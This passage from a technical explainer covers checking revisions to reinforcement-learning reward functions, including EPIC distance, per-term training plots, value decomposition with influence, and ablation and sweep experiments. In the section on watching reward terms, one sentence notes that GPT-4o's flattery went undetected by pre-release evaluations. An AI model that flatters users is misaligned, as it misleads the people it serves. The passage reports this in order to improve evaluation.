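Another way to examine a revision is to measure how much it changes the reward function. Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced a measure for this, EPIC, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). EPIC compares two reward functions on a sample of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state, without requiring a trained policy.

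EPIC first removes any potential-based shaping, which would make equivalent rewards look different. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024), which uses the distance in its own training method, gives the formula as

$$C(r)(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\, r(s',A,S') - r(s,A,S') - \gamma\, r(S,A,S')\big]$$

where capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions. If someone adds shaping with a potential Φ, everything that involves Φ(s) and Φ(s′) cancels. Only the difference between the average potentials of S and S′ remains, and it is zero because both come from the same distribution. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards across the sample and converts it to a distance:

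$$d = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}$$

The EPIC distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in scale and shaping, about 0.71 for unrelated rewards, and 1 for opposite ones. *STARC* (2023), which provides a general framework for such measures, describes EPIC as removing the shaping, putting both rewards on the same scale, and measuring how far apart they are.

A small distance limits how badly the best policy for one reward can do on the other, but it doesn't show whether a revision is an improvement. Suppose that, after the adjustment, a new term is uncorrelated with the old reward and varies just as much across the sample. Adding the term with a weight of 0.5 moves the reward by 0.23, and so does adding it with a weight of −0.5, which rewards the behavior it was meant to punish.

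The EPIC distance also depends on which transitions the designer samples, as *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out. If no sampled transition involves a collision, raising the collision penalty from 10 to 18,000 gives a distance of 0. EPIC also samples S and S′ independently, so its adjustment can include jumps that no robot could make, such as going from lying on the ground to running within a fiftieth of a second.

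Results on how well EPIC predicts performance are mixed. Gleave and colleagues found that a learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward predicted how well policies trained on it would do, even in unseen environments. But in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, which used EPIC to compare revised rewards with the originals, the rank correlations between distance and the trained policy's score were only −0.08 and +0.08 on two groups of tasks. One possible reason is that most of the revised rewards were already fairly close to the originals. EPIC may be able to separate bad rewards from good ones but not to rank the good ones.

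Both comparisons measure distance from a trusted reward, which the designer of a new reward doesn't have. The designer can instead measure the distance from the previous version, which at least shows whether a revision that should have been minor was.

### Watching each term during training

Once training begins, the easiest check is to plot each reward term separately. If an old term falls while the new one rises, the two may conflict. The plots should also include objectives that have no term. OpenAI's evaluations before the GPT-4o release, for example, missed the model's flattery because none of them measured it.

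Plots of each reward term during training can be misleading. If a robot begins to fall after 5 seconds instead of 20, its total energy penalty shrinks by about three-quarters, and its energy use seems to have improved. Plotting the average per second avoids this. A decline may also be temporary. Liu and colleagues' smallest mathematics model lost correctness while it learned to be brief, but later regained much of what it had lost.

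A designer can also record many episodes and calculate the correlation between two terms' scores. A strong positive correlation seems to show that the terms are compatible, but this can be badly wrong early in training. Suppose three early policies and the three best possible policies score as follows:

| Stage | Speed and safety scores | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Early policies | (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) | +1 |
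| Best policies | (6, 2), (4, 4), (2, 6) | −1 |
| All six together | | 0 |

Early in training, the speed and safety scores rise together because both depend on basic skill. A robot that has learned not to fall over is both faster and safer than one that hasn't. From (3, 3), it can still improve on both objectives by moving to (4, 4). The conflict becomes visible only at (4, 4), where any further gain in speed reduces safety. More recordings from early training would not reveal the conflict, because training has not yet produced the policies that show it.

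A designer can also make the opposite mistake. If they look only at episodes in which the speed and safety scores add up to about 8, every episode with more speed must have less safety, so the two terms will seem to conflict even if a better policy could improve both.

### Component values and influence

Correlations describe what an agent has done. A critic's estimates show what the agent can expect from each action, and MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, split these estimates by term. A normal critic learns a single Q-value, Q(s, a), for taking action a in state s. Theirs learns a separate value for each term and adds them up using the reward's weights:

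$$Q(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\,Q_i(s,a)$$

They then measure how much each term affects the agent's choice of action. Write Q₋ᵢ for the total without term i. The influence of the term is

$$I_i(s) = \lambda\,\big\lVert \nabla_a Q(s,a) - \nabla_a Q_{-i}(s,a) \big\rVert$$

where ∇ₐ is the gradient with respect to the action, not the network's parameters, and λ is a step size. Removing term i from the total takes away exactly wᵢQᵢ, so a term's influence is simply λ times the steepness of its own contribution. Dividing by the sum over all terms gives each term's share.

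A term can therefore be very large and have no influence. Suppose a car has only one control, a throttle a, and three terms with these invented values:

| Term | Value at throttle a | Value at a = 1 | Slope at a = 1 | Share of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Speed | 4a | 4 | 4 | 67% |
| Energy | −a² | −1 | −2 | 33% |

Survival makes up 100 of the 103 points, but the car gets those points at any throttle, so the term doesn't affect the choice of throttle. The slopes for speed and energy have opposite signs, so a change in throttle that raises one term lowers the other, as with conflicting gradients in multi-task training. The influence formula drops the signs, so a designer looking for conflict should also check the slopes. At the best throttle, a = 2, the slopes are 4 and −4, and speed and energy each have half the influence, so an even split between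 opposed terms can mean that the agent has found the right balance.

#### What the extra estimates cost

Learning several values is harder than learning one. MacGlashan and colleagues compared their method with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous control, on eight simulated tasks with ten training runs each. A simple version of their method did clearly worse than soft actor-critic.

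One cause was soft actor-critic's safeguard against overestimation, which is to train two critics and use the lower estimate. The simple version took the lower estimate for each reward term separately. If one critic predicts 5 and 1 for two terms and the other predicts 2 and 4, both totals are 6, but the separate minimums add up to 3. The researchers corrected this by taking every term's estimate from the critic with the lower total.

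They also added CAGrad, the method for reconciling gradients, to the critics' training. This version did slightly better than soft actor-critic overall, though its scores varied more. Without CAGrad, it did worse than the other methods on Ant, a four-legged robot, because episodes there rarely end early and the critics made large errors when one did.

#### A walker that stood still

The study's most useful diagnosis was of a simulated two-legged robot on an obstacle course, whose reward included a bonus for moving forward and a penalty for falling. Early in training, the penalty had much more influence than the bonus, and the expected value of moving forward was close to zero. The robot had learned to stand still because nearly every attempt to walk ended in a fall.

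MacGlashan and colleagues started the weight on the penalty for falling near 0.01 and raised it to 1 during training. The robot then made much more progress early in training. It would eventually have learned to walk without the change, and the final reward was the same in both cases, so the problem was in the training and not in the objectives. Knox and colleagues had suggested this remedy for collision penalties.

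Low influence is harder to interpret. In Lunar Lander, several terms never had much influence, and MacGlashan and colleagues say these may be unnecessary or need more attention. But the crash penalty's influence started high and then fell, probably because the agent had learned to avoid crashing. Removing the penalty at that point might bring the crashes back.

Influence is also only as reliable as the critic's estimates. In Lunar Lander, the critic's estimates for the landing bonus were wrong at the end of each episode because the simulator waited many steps after touchdown before giving the bonus, and the agent's inputs didn't change during the wait. Adding an input for the time since the spacecraft had stopped made the estimates much more accurate. Comparing each estimate with the reward the agent receives is therefore a sensible first step.

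#### Values for one policy only

MacGlashan and colleagues warn that component values describe only the current policy, so they can't be used to predict what the agent will do after retraining with new weights. For the delivery robots, raising the weight on deliveries from 7 to 8 changes the best policy from B to A. We can calculate from B's component values that its own total will rise from 151 to 159, but not that A now scores 160.

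### Short runs with and without a term

Unlike plots, correlations and component values, experiments that measure the effect of retraining need extra training runs. The simplest experiment trains one agent with the new term and one without it, and compares them on every objective. A sweep trains agents at several weights for the new term. A removal test retrains with each term taken out of the full reward in turn. The table gives the number of runs for a reward with ten terms, including the new one.

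| Experiment | One run per version | Five runs per version |
|---|---|---|
| With and without the new term | 2 | 10 |
| New term at five weights, including 0 | 5 | 25 |
| Full reward, then each term removed | 11 | 55 |
| The same, plus each pair of terms removed | 56 | 280 |
| Every term at four other weights, one at a time | 41 | 205 |
| Every subset of the ten terms | 1,024 | 5,120 |

Repeated runs matter because two agents trained on the same reward can differ by more than the effect of a term.

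A sweep can reveal a jump that a single comparison would miss. If the parcel team had tried low-wear weights of 0, 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, the best policy would have been P3 at weights up to 0.25 and the nearly motionless P4 at 0.5 and 1. A team that tested only 0.125 would have concluded that the term was harmless, and one that tested only 0.5 might have blamed the idea of penalizing wear instead of the weight.

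Removing one term at a time can fail to identify the cause when several terms produce the same fault. Suppose all three of the parcel robot's penalties had a weight of 1.2. P4 would win with all three in place and would still win after the team removed any one, so no single penalty would appear to be the cause. P2 would win again only if the team removed the smoothness and low-wear penalties together.

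Short runs from scratch have the same weakness as early correlations, since they may stop before the agent reaches any trade-off. It may be better to continue training the current policy, once with the new term and once without it. That policy is probably already close to the point where objectives compete, so a conflict should appear sooner. However, the agent may stay close to its old behavior and miss a very different policy that does well on all the objectives.

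### An order of checks for one new term

The order below combines these methods and assumes a reward with ten terms, including the new one, and five runs per version. None of the studies tested the order as a whole or measured how often an early check correctly predicts a conflict that appears at the end of training.

| Step | Training runs | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Score an idle agent, a serious failure and a success under the old and new rewards | 0 | Knox and colleagues found faults in published rewards this way but did not train agents on corrected ones |
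| 2. Rank about a dozen varied recordings, and examine each pair whose order changes | 0 | Two studies, each with 11 practitioners, found that a score for agreement helped |
| 3. Multiply the new weight by the largest possible gain on the new term | 0 | Proven as a limit on the loss in the old reward, if training finds the best policy |
| 4. Continue training the current policy with and without the term, and plot every objective and each term's influence | 10 | MacGlashan and colleagues showed the use of influence in a few worked examples |
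| 5. Add runs at a quarter, half and twice the proposed weight | 15 | Sweeps are common, but their value as an early warning is untested |
| 6. If an old objective has suffered, remove each of the other nine terms in turn | 45 | Removal tests are common, but they miss faults that several terms share |
| 7. Train the chosen version to full length and compare it with the old policy on every objective | 5 | This measures the final result directly |

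The first three steps may take an afternoon, and they can rule out a bad term or weight before any training. A team that can do only a few runs after that should probably skip the removal tests and do full-length runs with two or three different weights, because a conflict between good policies may not show up earlier in training.
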